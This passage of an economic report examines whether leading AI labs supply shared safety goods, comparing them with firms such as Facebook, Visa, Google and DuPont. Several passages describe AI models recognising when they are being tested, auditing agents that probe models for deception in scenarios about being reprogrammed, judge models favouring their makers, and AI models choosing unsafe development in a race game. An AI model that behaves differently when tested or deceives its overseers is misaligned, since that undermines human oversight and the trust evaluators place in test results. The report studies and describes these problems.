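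One member of each group, the "star", had 76 tokens and the others had 48 each. They could put tokens into any of 12 projects, but a project paid off only if it received at least 132 tokens, so it needed at least three contributors. The star's favorite project paid the star a bonus of 39 and the others 27. A project that the others preferred paid the star 21 and the others 33. In some groups the others had a single favorite, and in the rest they had three equally good ones. The table shows how often each kind of project succeeded.

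| When the star contributed | Others had three favorites: star's project / theirs | Others had one favorite: star's project / theirs |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the others | 34% / 14% | 0% / 59% |
| First | 60% / 16% | 31% / 37% |
| Last | 38% / 25% | 19% / 61% |

When the others had no obvious common choice, the star usually got the outcome it wanted, especially when it went first. The others earned an average of 177 points a round when the star went first, compared with 127 when everyone chose at once, because far fewer projects failed. The star also contributed about twice as much as each of the others toward a successful project.

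When a majority shared a single favorite project, the star's project never succeeded if all four members chose at the same time, but it succeeded almost as often as the majority's if the star chose first. Corazzini and colleagues' conclusion that such a majority gets its own project whenever the star contributes is therefore a little too strong. A rich member that moves early can strongly influence what the group adopts, even without any power to punish or exclude. Smaller labs that want a different standard would do well to agree on one before the leader publishes its own.

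### People and AI models in an AI race

Two experiments from 2026 put the players in an AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people recruited online, 340 of whom completed the study. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid 1.4 more. After five rounds, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player in front won 100, but could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

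Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent, the comparison the researchers had planned, made no difference. People's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. According to the paper's tables, unsafe play was somewhat more common when the maximum was 10 percent, although a figure caption mistakenly reverses this.

The rival's last move seemed to matter more. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe development more than doubled after the rival had done so. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the association was much weaker and just short of statistically significant.

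The evidence for the paper's title is even weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often mainly after a round in which both players had been safe, and even that result was significant only when the analysis included each player's first move. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so copying a rival is a plausible explanation for the data, and fear of falling behind is a more doubtful one.

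Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent). When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the order reversed, with 50 percent when it was last and 63 percent when it was leading.

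Some of the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Larger models may well do better. Even so, behavior that changes this much with the model and the prompt is a poor guide to what a company would do.

In both experiments, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so playing safe did not protect the rival from a disaster, whereas restraint does in Gan's model. No player started with a lasting advantage, either. Neither experiment therefore tests whether a dominant lab would slow down to reduce a danger that everyone shares.

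### From players to companies

Reuben and Riedl paid their participants about €14 for an hour, and Corazzini and colleagues paid about €17 for an hour and a half. These stakes are small, but a larger difference from the AI industry is that putting a token in the shared account never helps one member take customers from another. The participants therefore lacked one reason to hold back, and close competitors would probably give less than they did.

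Companies also answer to shareholders and consult lawyers, and they may act less on resentment or gratitude than a student given 20 tokens in an experiment. The finding most likely to apply to AI companies is therefore the one that self-interest also predicts: the strong member pays for most of what the group gets, and the others add little. Followers who match a leader's contribution do so at their own expense. An AI company's managers might do the same, but they would have to justify the cost to their investors.

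## What dominant firms did in other industries

Several large companies in other industries have supplied shared goods or pushed for rules that bound others. Facebook gave away its server designs, Visa set security rules for everyone who handled its card data, Google used its browser to change how websites prove their identity, and DuPont backed a treaty restricting its own product. These cases can be compared by what the firm shared, who paid, what the firm gained, who could refuse and who later held control. All four efforts took hold, so they don't show how often such efforts fail.

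### Facebook's server designs

In 2009 Facebook began to redesign its data centers from scratch because its user numbers and costs were growing so fast. The first center built this way, in Prineville, Oregon, did the same work as its older ones with 38 percent less energy and at 24 percent lower cost, according to Facebook's *Building Efficient Data Centers with the Open Compute Project* (2011). In April 2011 the company published the specifications, from motherboards to battery cabinets. It founded the Open Compute Project with Intel, Rackspace, Goldman Sachs and the engineer Andy Bechtolsheim to develop them further (Facebook 2021).

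Facebook needed the server designs anyway, so it gave up little by publishing them. Ortutay and Metz (2011) reported in *To boost innovation, Facebook opens server designs* that the company hoped to benefit from other people's improvements. It also stood to gain as a buyer. Manufacturers that make the same plain hardware have to compete on price and power consumption, and SiliconANGLE (2015) pointed out that competition on both saves Facebook money. By then the company claimed to have saved more than $2 billion, though the designs would presumably have saved some of that even if Facebook had kept them secret.

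Facebook sells advertising, so it loses no customers when a bank uses its shared designs to run cheaper servers. An AI lab that shares its methods with rivals could lose customers to them.

Any company could refuse Facebook's server designs, and many were unable to use them. Facebook had left out features that ordinary servers have built in, and most organizations lacked the engineers to replace them with software. Server makers may have felt less free to ignore the designs. MIT Technology Review suggested that Hewlett-Packard and Dell took an interest because their customers were starting to rent computing from a few huge cloud operators instead of buying machines.

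Facebook gave up formal control of the Open Compute Project within months of its launch, according to Information Age's *Independence for Facebook's open source hardware project*. The project is now a non-profit, and its 2019 summit featured 178 member companies and 124 products, according to TechTarget's *Open Compute Project influence, open source hardware gain momentum*. Those figures measure interest better than use, since a company can join without buying a server.

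### Visa's security rules

Visa contributed a set of rules, and other companies bore most of the cost. In 1999 Visa USA wrote a security program for online card payments, and in June 2001 it made the program compulsory for shops and mail-order firms too, according to HelpSystems' *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard (DSS)*. The rules that grew out of it are mostly basic precautions. Visa's *Security Standards* lists twelve, including installing a firewall, changing default passwords, and encrypting card data sent over public networks.

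A shop that loses card data exposes its customers to fraud at other shops, so without a rule it has too little reason to protect the data. Visa had a reason to set a rule because it gained from cardholders' confidence in its cards. A shop could refuse the rule only by giving up Visa payments, which few could afford to do.

Visa and MasterCard ran separate security programs, and merchants had to satisfy both. O'Reilly's *PCI DSS* gives this double burden as the reason for the common standard of 2004, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI). O'Reilly and HelpSystems describe the standard as a joint product of the two networks, while Verizon's *The history of PCI compliance* credits Visa with the first version, which came out under Visa's brand.

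In September 2006 a new council took over the standard. The IT History Society lists the council's founders as the card companies American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa. Each agreed to use the standard in its own compliance program. Visa therefore shared control of the text but kept control of enforcement. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* still requires everyone who stores, processes or transmits Visa card data to demonstrate compliance regularly.

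PCI gave merchants one set of requirements instead of several, though merchants were not among its founders. It is better evidence about control than about safety, because a mandate alone does not show how many merchants complied or how much theft it prevented.

### Google's browser

When a browser opens a secure website, it checks a certificate that confirms who runs the site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and most can issue one for any site. A single careless authority can therefore let an attacker impersonate a bank, which makes the system's security a weakest-link good. In 2011 an authority wrongly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it against internet users in Iran.

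Google became the main backer of Certificate Transparency, a system for detecting wrongly issued website certificates. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and the log returns a signed promise to include it. The browser rejects certificates that lack these promises. Domain owners can then watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

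*Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google made certificate logging compulsory in its Chrome browser, which had more than two billion installations. From early 2015, Chrome stopped displaying a company's name beside the web address if its premium certificate wasn't in the logs. Google then required logging from certificate authorities that had made mistakes, such as Symantec in 2016. From July 2018, it extended the rule to every certificate issued after April 2018.

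By early September 2018 the rule covered 42.6 percent of Chrome's secure connections, and 99.5 percent of those complied. Google had announced its plan for premium certificates in September 2013, but most certificate authorities began to include the log promises only in the month before the 2015 deadline. This timing suggests that they responded much more to the penalty than to the availability of the tool. Six of the study's eight authors worked at Google, but the timing data come from public logs that anyone can check.

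Google paid for engineering and for its own logs, and it risked losing users. People may switch browsers when Chrome displays an error on a page that another browser opens. Users mentioned other browsers in 14 of the 75 help-forum threads the researchers read. In return, Google got better protection for its own sites and for everyone who used Chrome. The certificate authorities had to pay for changes to their own systems.

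Chrome's size alone did not guarantee adoption. Google also supported key pinning, in which each website tells browsers which cryptographic keys to accept, but very few sites adopted it and Google eventually decided to drop it. Stark and colleagues think the logs were adopted more widely because a few dozen authorities and hosting companies could adopt them for their customers, whereas key pinning required every site owner to act.

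Google has also pressed websites to encrypt their traffic. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that encrypted pages rose from 30–45 percent of Chrome page visits in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020. It also announced that from October 2026 Chrome would warn users by default before opening an unencrypted public site. Outside figures also show a rise, though they don't confirm the exact level. EFF (2017), a digital rights group, put the encrypted share at about half of internet traffic in February 2017 and at 66 percent of pages by the end of that year.

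Google was only partly responsible for the spread of encryption, because encryption also became cheaper. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that charges nothing, now issues most certificates of the simplest type, according to Grindal et al. (2024). Small sites could therefore meet Google's demand without buying a certificate, though doing so still took some work.

The logs also made other companies depend on Google. Chrome at first required a promise from at least one Google-run log, so an authority could not issue a working certificate if Google's logs were down. A contributor to *Security Research*, a Let's Encrypt forum thread, called this a single point of failure and cited a November 2018 outage that disrupted Let's Encrypt. In 2022 Google's *Chrome CT Policy Update* ended the requirement, though certificates still need promises from more than one operator. A 2025 presentation at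 transparency.dev lists Cloudflare and DigiCert among the other log operators, but Chrome's engineers still monitor the logs and can retire one that fails.

The industry also has a joint rule-making body, the CA/Browser Forum, in which 55 certificate authorities and 11 browser makers had votes in 2023, according to Grindal (2023). *WebPKI and governance of Trust* (2023) treats the forum as a case of private companies supplying a global collective good. That description seems fair, but Google does not need the forum's consent to change Chrome's own policy. Google's *Moving Forward, Together* says some changes may go through the forum and others only into that policy. An earlier version of the policy let the company add or remove authorities "as it deems appropriate for user safety."

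### DuPont and the ozone layer

Visa and Google set rules for companies that depended on them, but DuPont needed governments to impose the limit it wanted on its direct competitors.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that were used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. At the time, DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a detailed study of the company's interests. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also campaigned against regulation.

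A ban on CFCs in American aerosols took effect in 1978 and caused American producers to lose an estimated 20 percent of the world market, while European firms went on selling. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes around 1980 because no customer would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal.

In September 1986, a year after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont called for worldwide limits on CFCs. It said that models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew several-fold, and that substitutes could be on sale in about five years if someone provided the incentives. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in CFCs. In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making them, a business with $600 million in annual sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* noted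 that the company's chairman had refused to do so three weeks earlier.

Maxwell and Briscoe explain the change largely by profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few other firms could make them. At five times the price, a producer could lose 60 percent of its volume and still double its revenue, though the substitutes also cost more to make. Only a government could create this market, by restricting CFCs. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, later quoted a DuPont manager as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle."

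Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations, disagrees in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). He says that the 1986 shift was a response to scientific evidence and that DuPont had no secret substitute. The company had done no further research since about 1980, and the main technical advances came from 1988 onward. Throughout the negotiations, DuPont and other American producers protested that they had agreed to a freeze, not a 50 percent cut.

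Parson traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article by researchers who had interviewed executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor. The description fits an article by Maxwell and Sanford Weiner. But in their later study, Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont had made only limited progress on substitutes, and they mention a breakthrough only as something European producers suspected.

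Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the idea by comparing patents that mentioned 14 candidate substitutes with patents that mentioned other industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection with ozone. After the treaty, patents that mentioned the substitutes rose by about 400 percent relative to the comparison group, or by 135 percent with a more cautious method. The rise was gradual and became statistically clear only in 1989, whereas patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed if companies had been hiding finished inventions.

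This is good evidence against a secret breakthrough, but it doesn't settle DuPont's motive, since the company could have expected to win a contest that had barely begun. The timing fits Parson's account better, because DuPont moved after new scientific findings. DuPont's resistance to deep cuts also fits that account better, since a company interested only in selling substitutes would have welcomed them. The terms DuPont asked for fit Maxwell and Briscoe's account. It wanted worldwide limits that gave its European rivals no advantage, as one would expect after the aerosol ban, and it preferred a treaty to the stricter American law that otherwise looked likely.

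Whatever its motive, the result was good for the ozone layer. Production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade. Dugoua credits the treaty's trade restrictions, which made it costly for a country to stay out of the treaty. Among producers, small firms that could not make the substitutes lost the most, especially in developing countries.

DuPont did not control what followed. In 1990 the US Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped cleaning them, so they did not need DuPont's replacement. Falkner (2005) argues that companies that used CFCs became more important to the treaty's development after 1987. Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerant business, continued to seek help from regulators. The Intercept (2018) reported that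 the company had asked the US environmental regulator to ensure a "level playing field" against much smaller makers of natural refrigerants.

### Nuclear operators without a leader

In the American nuclear industry, by contrast, no operator was dominant and many operators policed one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the advice of a presidential panel. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other operators. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, it also shows chief executives a ranking of all the plants, from best to worst, in a closed session every year.

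Every company that operates or builds a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) since INPO began, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. The operators had seen that one company's mistakes could hurt them all. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard study of INPO, Rees calls its success surprising.

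Nuclear operators cooperated for financial reasons as well as out of fear. American law makes them share the cost of a large accident, and the commentator Devanney argues that this made each one an insurer of the others. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, so membership is effectively mandatory.

INPO has also always operated alongside a federal regulator, the NRC, so nobody can say how safe the plants would have been under INPO alone. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review for Congress, found that INPO had no legal authority over the plant operators, and that the operators had not created it to replace the NRC. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Engineering Inspections* (2017) calls independent government oversight the public's best protection. When a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling in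 2010, the commission's co-chairman said the body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

### How far the comparison holds for AI

| Case | What others could check | Cost of refusing | Did it bind direct competitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server designs | Whether hardware met the specification | None | No |
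| Card security | Firewalls, passwords, encryption | Loss of card payments | No, mainly merchants |
| Web certificates | Each certificate, automatically | Errors in Chrome | No, mainly certificate authorities |
| CFCs | Amounts produced and traded | Trade restrictions | Yes |
| Nuclear plants | Operations, by visiting inspectors | Pressure from peers and insurers | Most did not compete closely |
| AI safety | Published policies and test results | High for a lab's customers, low for its rivals | It would have to |

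In the older cases, someone could usually tell whether a company had complied. Chrome, for example, takes about two thousandths of a second to check the logs' promises to record a certificate. Outsiders can also see whether an AI developer has published a safety policy or run a particular test. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good test result is weaker evidence than a valid certificate. Outsiders also cannot see a model that a lab is still using only internally.

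The products were also better understood than AI models are. Engineers know what a firewall does, and chemists had known of the CFC substitutes in theory for decades. An AI lab often learns what a new model can do only after training it. The ozone case suggests that this uncertainty need not rule out a limit. Because governments could count tonnes of CFCs, they were able to agree on the first cuts while the science of the ozone hole was still uncertain. A limit on AI would need a quantity as easy to count and as closely tied to the danger.

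Visa and Google could each shut a company out of something it needed. A leading lab has similar power over businesses that build on its model, so it could require them to use misuse filters or report incidents, much as Visa requires firewalls. It doesn't have this power over other frontier developers or people who download an open-weight model. A cloud or chip company is closer to Visa's position.

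DuPont is therefore the closest match for a lab that wants its rivals to slow down. It got limits on CFCs through a treaty backed by trade restrictions, and it had a new product to sell once CFCs were gone. A lab that slows down has no comparable new source of revenue unless customers will pay substantially more for a safer model.

AI developers, like nuclear operators, fear another company's accident. But utilities in 1979 mostly sold power in their own territories, so an operator could let a neighbor's engineers inspect its plant without losing customers to the neighbor. An AI lab that did the same would be showing its methods to a competitor. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would probably have to use independent evaluators, and it would need a government that could stop a developer from operating if the developer refused to let them in.

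## The record of shared safety tools

Leading AI developers have given away testing programs, misuse filters and technical specifications, and have paid into a few shared funds. Most of these contributions cost little compared with what the companies spend on their own models. Researchers and governments use some of the tools heavily, but there is much less evidence that rival labs do.

### Petri, a tool for auditing models

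A researcher who tests by hand whether a model deceives people has to build a mock workplace, put the model to work in it and read the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a program that automates most of this work. The researcher writes a short instruction describing a scenario. For example, the model might advise a wealth management firm and find files showing that the firm will reprogram it the next day to favor high-risk investments. An "auditor" model then plays the people in the scenario and invents the files and software. If one approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A "judge" model scores the transcript for traits such as deceiving users.

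Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with 111 of these instructions and tried it on 14 models. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took turns as auditor and judge, because a judge might favor its own maker's models. Anthropic found slight evidence of this bias. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of instructions to 181 and aimed to make tests harder for models to recognize. A checking program now rejects any implausible move by the auditor before the tested model sees it. Together with more realistic instructions, this reduced test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47 percent.

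*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in May that Anthropic had passed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Anthropic wanted the industry to see Petri's results as neutral, which is hard while one of the tested companies owns the test. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the nonprofit now develops the tool with a team from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The third version, released with the handover, has an add-on called Dish, which runs a test with the instructions and surrounding software the model would have in real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tests Dish on coding agents.

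AISI used Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the tool's release, and later made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) calls Petri a leading tool and lists several studies that used it, including an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Petri can also run without any Anthropic model. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers ran 1,500 audits on each of several versions of an OpenAI model, with another OpenAI model as both auditor and judge.

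There is less sign that competing labs use Petri. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* doesn't mention it, but describes similar auditor agents, which change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI may use both. On the public evidence, though, Petri is a shared tool for researchers and governments more than for the companies that build frontier models.

Anthropic doesn't say how much Petri cost to develop. It came out of MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, two training programs for researchers, so the cost was probably small by a lab's standards. Users pay for the models Petri calls. Meridian Labs says a full audit, with more than 170 instructions and up to 30 conversation turns each, usually takes a few hours and costs a "non-trivial" amount.

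### A filter with few downloads

A conventional misuse filter is trained on thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe. The training data doesn't include the rule behind the labels, so the filter's owner has to retrain it whenever the rule changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a filter that takes a written policy along with the content, reasons about how the policy applies and classifies the content. A gaming forum could write a policy against posts about cheating and revise it the next day without retraining the filter. The filter is a public version of Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses on its own products.

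OpenAI published the filter in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. A usage policy also applies, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*. Once a company has published a filter's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't take them back, so the filter is no longer a club good. OpenAI's nonprofit partner ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) emphasizes this permanence in its announcement, *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*.

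Few people seem to have taken up the offer. The download page for the larger version, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, lists 5,595 downloads in a month. Downloads are a rough measure, since a single copy could screen posts for millions of people and the smaller version has its own count. But OpenAI still labels both versions a research preview and does not offer them through its paid API.

The limits OpenAI describes in its own filter help explain the low number. A conventional filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and reasoning about every post takes much time and computing power. To limit this, OpenAI uses small, fast filters to pick out the content that Safety Reasoner should examine. An outside platform would have to build a similar arrangement, and the larger version needs an Nvidia H100, an expensive data center chip. A small platform may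 not be able to afford that, and a large one probably already has a filter.

Platforms can also use other free filters. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, has about a tenth as many parameters as OpenAI's larger filter and can check images as well as text. It labels content safe or unsafe and names the category of harm. Meta made it by cutting down one of the Llama 4 models, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists it as the company's latest filter and as compatible with those models. Meta's license is more restrictive than Apache 2.0. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need Meta's permission, so Meta can refuse its largest rivals.

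Nvidia offers Llama Guard 4 on its own site and has trained a separate filter from an older Llama model, according to NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025). This is reuse by another large company, but Nvidia mainly sells chips, so it gains when anyone runs a filter and loses little if Meta's models improve.

Petri probably spread further than OpenAI's filter because each user benefits when others use it too. If AISI and a university run the same audit, they can compare results. A forum that screens posts about cheating gains nothing when another forum uses the same filter, and each has to write its own policy. Petri's users are also specialists whose job is to test models, so they don't need to be persuaded to run audits. But the difference in actual use may be smaller than it looks, because researchers name their tools in papers, while platforms rarely say which filters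 they run.

### Marking what AI produces

Google's SynthID hides a signal in text, images, audio or video that an AI model produces. When a model writes text, it usually has several plausible choices for the next word. SynthID uses a secret key to score each candidate and makes the model more likely to choose high-scoring words. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether a passage scores higher than expected by chance. The signal is harder to detect in passages that are short or heavily rewritten.

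Google published the code for the text version in October 2024, so any developer can mark its own model's writing. A detector recognizes only text marked with a key it holds, so the code alone does not let a school or newspaper detect AI text in general. Someone who wants to deceive can also choose a model that leaves no mark. Marking is therefore close to a weakest-link good, and code shared by a large company helps little unless other developers use it too.

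Another approach is to attach a signed record of a file's origin to the file. The main group behind it is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and OpenAI sits on its steering committee, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Different companies can read such a record more easily than a secret signal, but it is also easier to remove.

### Specifications in the hands of foundations

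The most successful technology Anthropic has given its rivals is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI models to connect to outside software and data rather than a safety tool. Five model companies and 100 software firms might need 500 separate connections without MCP. Because each company supports the protocol once, MCP reduces that to 105 implementations.

Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The Linux Foundation (2025), the nonprofit that hosts it, named Google, Microsoft and OpenAI alongside Anthropic among its top-tier members. The Agentic AI Foundation had 146 members early in 2026, and by July it had more than 200, according to OPAQUE (2026), a security company that had just joined. Membership is a better measure of interest than of use, as with Facebook's server designs, but competitors had an obvious reason to adopt MCP, because a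 model that can reach more software is a better product. A lab gains no such advantage from adopting a rival's safety test, and the results may embarrass it.

Control has also spread to other companies. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* lists a Cisco employee as chair of the reliability group and a Shopify employee as chair of the commerce group. Anthropic remains an influential member but can no longer change the protocol's governance alone.

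The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June 2026, deals more directly with safety. It plans to turn broad international standards into criteria that an assessor can check. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a hiring tool. One company supplies the model, another adapts it to judge candidates, a contractor connects it to the employer's records, and the employer chooses the settings. Under Appia's plan, the model's maker would show once that its part meets the relevant criteria, and the other companies could reuse that evidence.

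If eight customers would otherwise each assess the same model, Appia would let them share one assessment instead of doing eight, much as Tsoy's provider saves its customers from repeating its safety work. The foundation's 13 founding members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic or Meta. At its launch it had a plan but no finished specifications, so nobody could yet say whether assessors would use them.

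### Small sums of shared money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that runs the AI Safety Fund. The fund began in late 2023 with more than $10 million to pay outside researchers, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The forum chose one group of grantees from more than 100 proposals, so there was probably no shortage of good researchers. Some of the money came from outside the companies. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation names two charitable foundations and two wealthy individuals, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, as partners.

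The whole fund is about a tenth of the $100 million or more that Vipra and Korinek gave as the cost of training GPT-4. It is also small compared with what evaluators raise elsewhere. Transluce, a nonprofit, aimed to raise $11 million in a single year. METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, expected about $17 million from one philanthropic campaign, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). ROOST, which develops free safety tools for online platforms, has $27 million, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

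Labs spend far more on safety for their own products than on shared tools. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken as much as 16 percent of total compute in some launches. At that rate, a lab with $1 billion of compute would spend $160 million, sixteen times the size of the fund. The comparison is only illustrative, but it fits the economic theory of public goods. It also suggests that publishing a filter shares the cheaper part of the work, since whoever downloads it still has to pay to run it.

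The Frontier Model Forum also publishes methods, which costs less than making research grants. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how members test for dangerous abilities. A developer can compare a new model with one it has already judged safe, or test for a skill that would-be attackers usually lack. In the most demanding method, novices carry out a harmless imitation of a weapons project, some with the model's help and some without, and the developer measures how much the model improves their results.

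The report's list of common tests includes LAB-Bench for biology and SWE-bench for programming. Most tests on the list came from universities and nonprofits. The labs therefore use public goods in AI testing heavily, as well as supplying them.

### What governments and nonprofits supply

In May 2024, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) published Inspect, a free program for testing AI models. Inspect connects to different companies' models, gives them tasks and records the scores, so researchers don't have to write new software for each test. Anthropic built Petri, the best-known safety tool from a leading lab, on top of this government program 17 months later.

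UK AISI has since released optstop, a tool that saves money by ending a test once its result is precise enough. Governments also supply knowledge through the *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations (Bengio et al.).

Free-riding persists even with public support. Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. Its maintainers say its users include AISI, AISI's American counterpart CAISI, and METR, yet the maintainers have appealed for donations on a crowdfunding site.

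Petri seems to have been a modest project that did not need a dominant firm to pay for it. Anthropic's advantage was its experience building auditing agents to test its own models. OpenAI's size mattered more for its filter, which it adapted from a general-purpose model that few organizations could have afforded to train. Adapting the model cost less than training it. Nvidia likewise made its filter from a model that Meta had already paid for. Large labs seem hardest to replace when a safety tool is a by-product of a large model.

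Together, these suppliers still do not provide everything evaluators need. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that both AI companies and outside evaluators consider the science far from sufficient. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, told NPR that it is hard to ensure test results can be used to predict much about a model outside the test settings. More copies of the existing tools would not fix this, so somebody has to pay for research that may not produce a usable tool.

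### Why companies give tools away

A company can have several motives for the same gift. Its later behavior is better evidence of those motives than its announcement, where it will naturally stress the public benefit.

| Possible motive | What would support it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit | The company pays for upkeep after publicity fades | Anthropic updated Petri twice, then handed it over |
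| Reputation and hiring | The company stops publishing results when its models do badly | Claude did well in both of Anthropic's published comparisons |
| Lower costs | Outsiders' work improves the company's own testing | AISI helps develop a tool that Anthropic still uses |
| Demand for its products | The tool favors the company's own models | True of Llama Guard, less so of Petri |
| Influence over standards | The company resists criteria that its models would fail | Appia is too new to tell |

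Anthropic's results were good publicity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly tied with GPT-5 for first place in the original comparison, and Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well as GPT-5.2 in the next. Anthropic has used Petri on every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it can find and fix the failures that Petri is good at detecting before anyone else runs the test. But Anthropic also disclosed that recent Claude models recognize tests much more often than Google's do, and it warned that some of Sonnet 4.5's scores were probably slightly too favorable. A company interested only in its image would have disclosed neither. Its motives will face a harder test if Claude falls well behind in a future comparison.

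Anthropic's cost savings are easier to see. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an Anthropic study published three months after the handover, used Petri for its audits. Anthropic therefore benefits from upkeep that Meridian Labs and AISI now share. This benefit gives Anthropic a reason to want the tool to survive, and it does not make the gift less useful to anyone else.

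Petri may also bring Anthropic some revenue, because every audit needs a model to act as auditor and one to act as judge. The example commands in Meridian Labs' guide use Claude for both, but users can choose another company's model, as *Alignment Forecasting* did. OpenAI earns nothing directly when someone runs its published filter on their own machines. Offering the filter through its paid interface would have been a better way to increase sales.

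A company has a better chance of gaining influence through Appia than through a filter. Nemko Digital, part of a testing company that helped found Appia, tells potential members that joining early is "the chance to shape the criteria while they are still taking form." OpenAI says it wants to turn lessons from frontier development into open practices. That could mean passing on real expertise, or making its existing procedures the industry's definition of good practice. It would be easier to tell which if Appia considered a criterion that outside experts thought important but OpenAI's current models failed.

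### Tools that stay inside

Outsiders can count the safety tools a lab has published but not the ones it has kept. A lab that built three tools and published two would look as generous as one that built 20 and published two. The public record therefore can't show what share of its safety tools a lab gives away, or whether it keeps the best ones for itself.

Labs have disclosed a little about the safety tools they keep to themselves. OpenAI monitors its GPT-6 Astra model for misaligned behavior whenever the model uses tools for a customer. The monitoring system is similar to one OpenAI uses internally, and the company says it takes significant compute. OpenAI has also kept a model called Safety Reasoner, which is separate from the filter it published. The two performed about equally well on one older set of examples, and Safety Reasoner did slightly better on another, so the published filter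 does not seem to be much worse than the model OpenAI kept.

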